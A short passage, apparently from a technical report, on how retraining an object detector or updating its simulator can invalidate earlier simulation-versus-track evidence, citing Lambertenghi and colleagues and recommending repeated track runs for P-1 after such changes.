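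Any of these comparisons can become outdated. Retraining the detector changes which flaws in the simulated images matter, and a simulator update can make fog more realistic but rain less so. Lambertenghi and colleagues recommend working out which evidence a change affects, rather than reusing or repeating all of it, but they list the methods for doing so as future research. Until such methods exist, a change to P-1's frozen simulator or detector should mean repeating the track runs.
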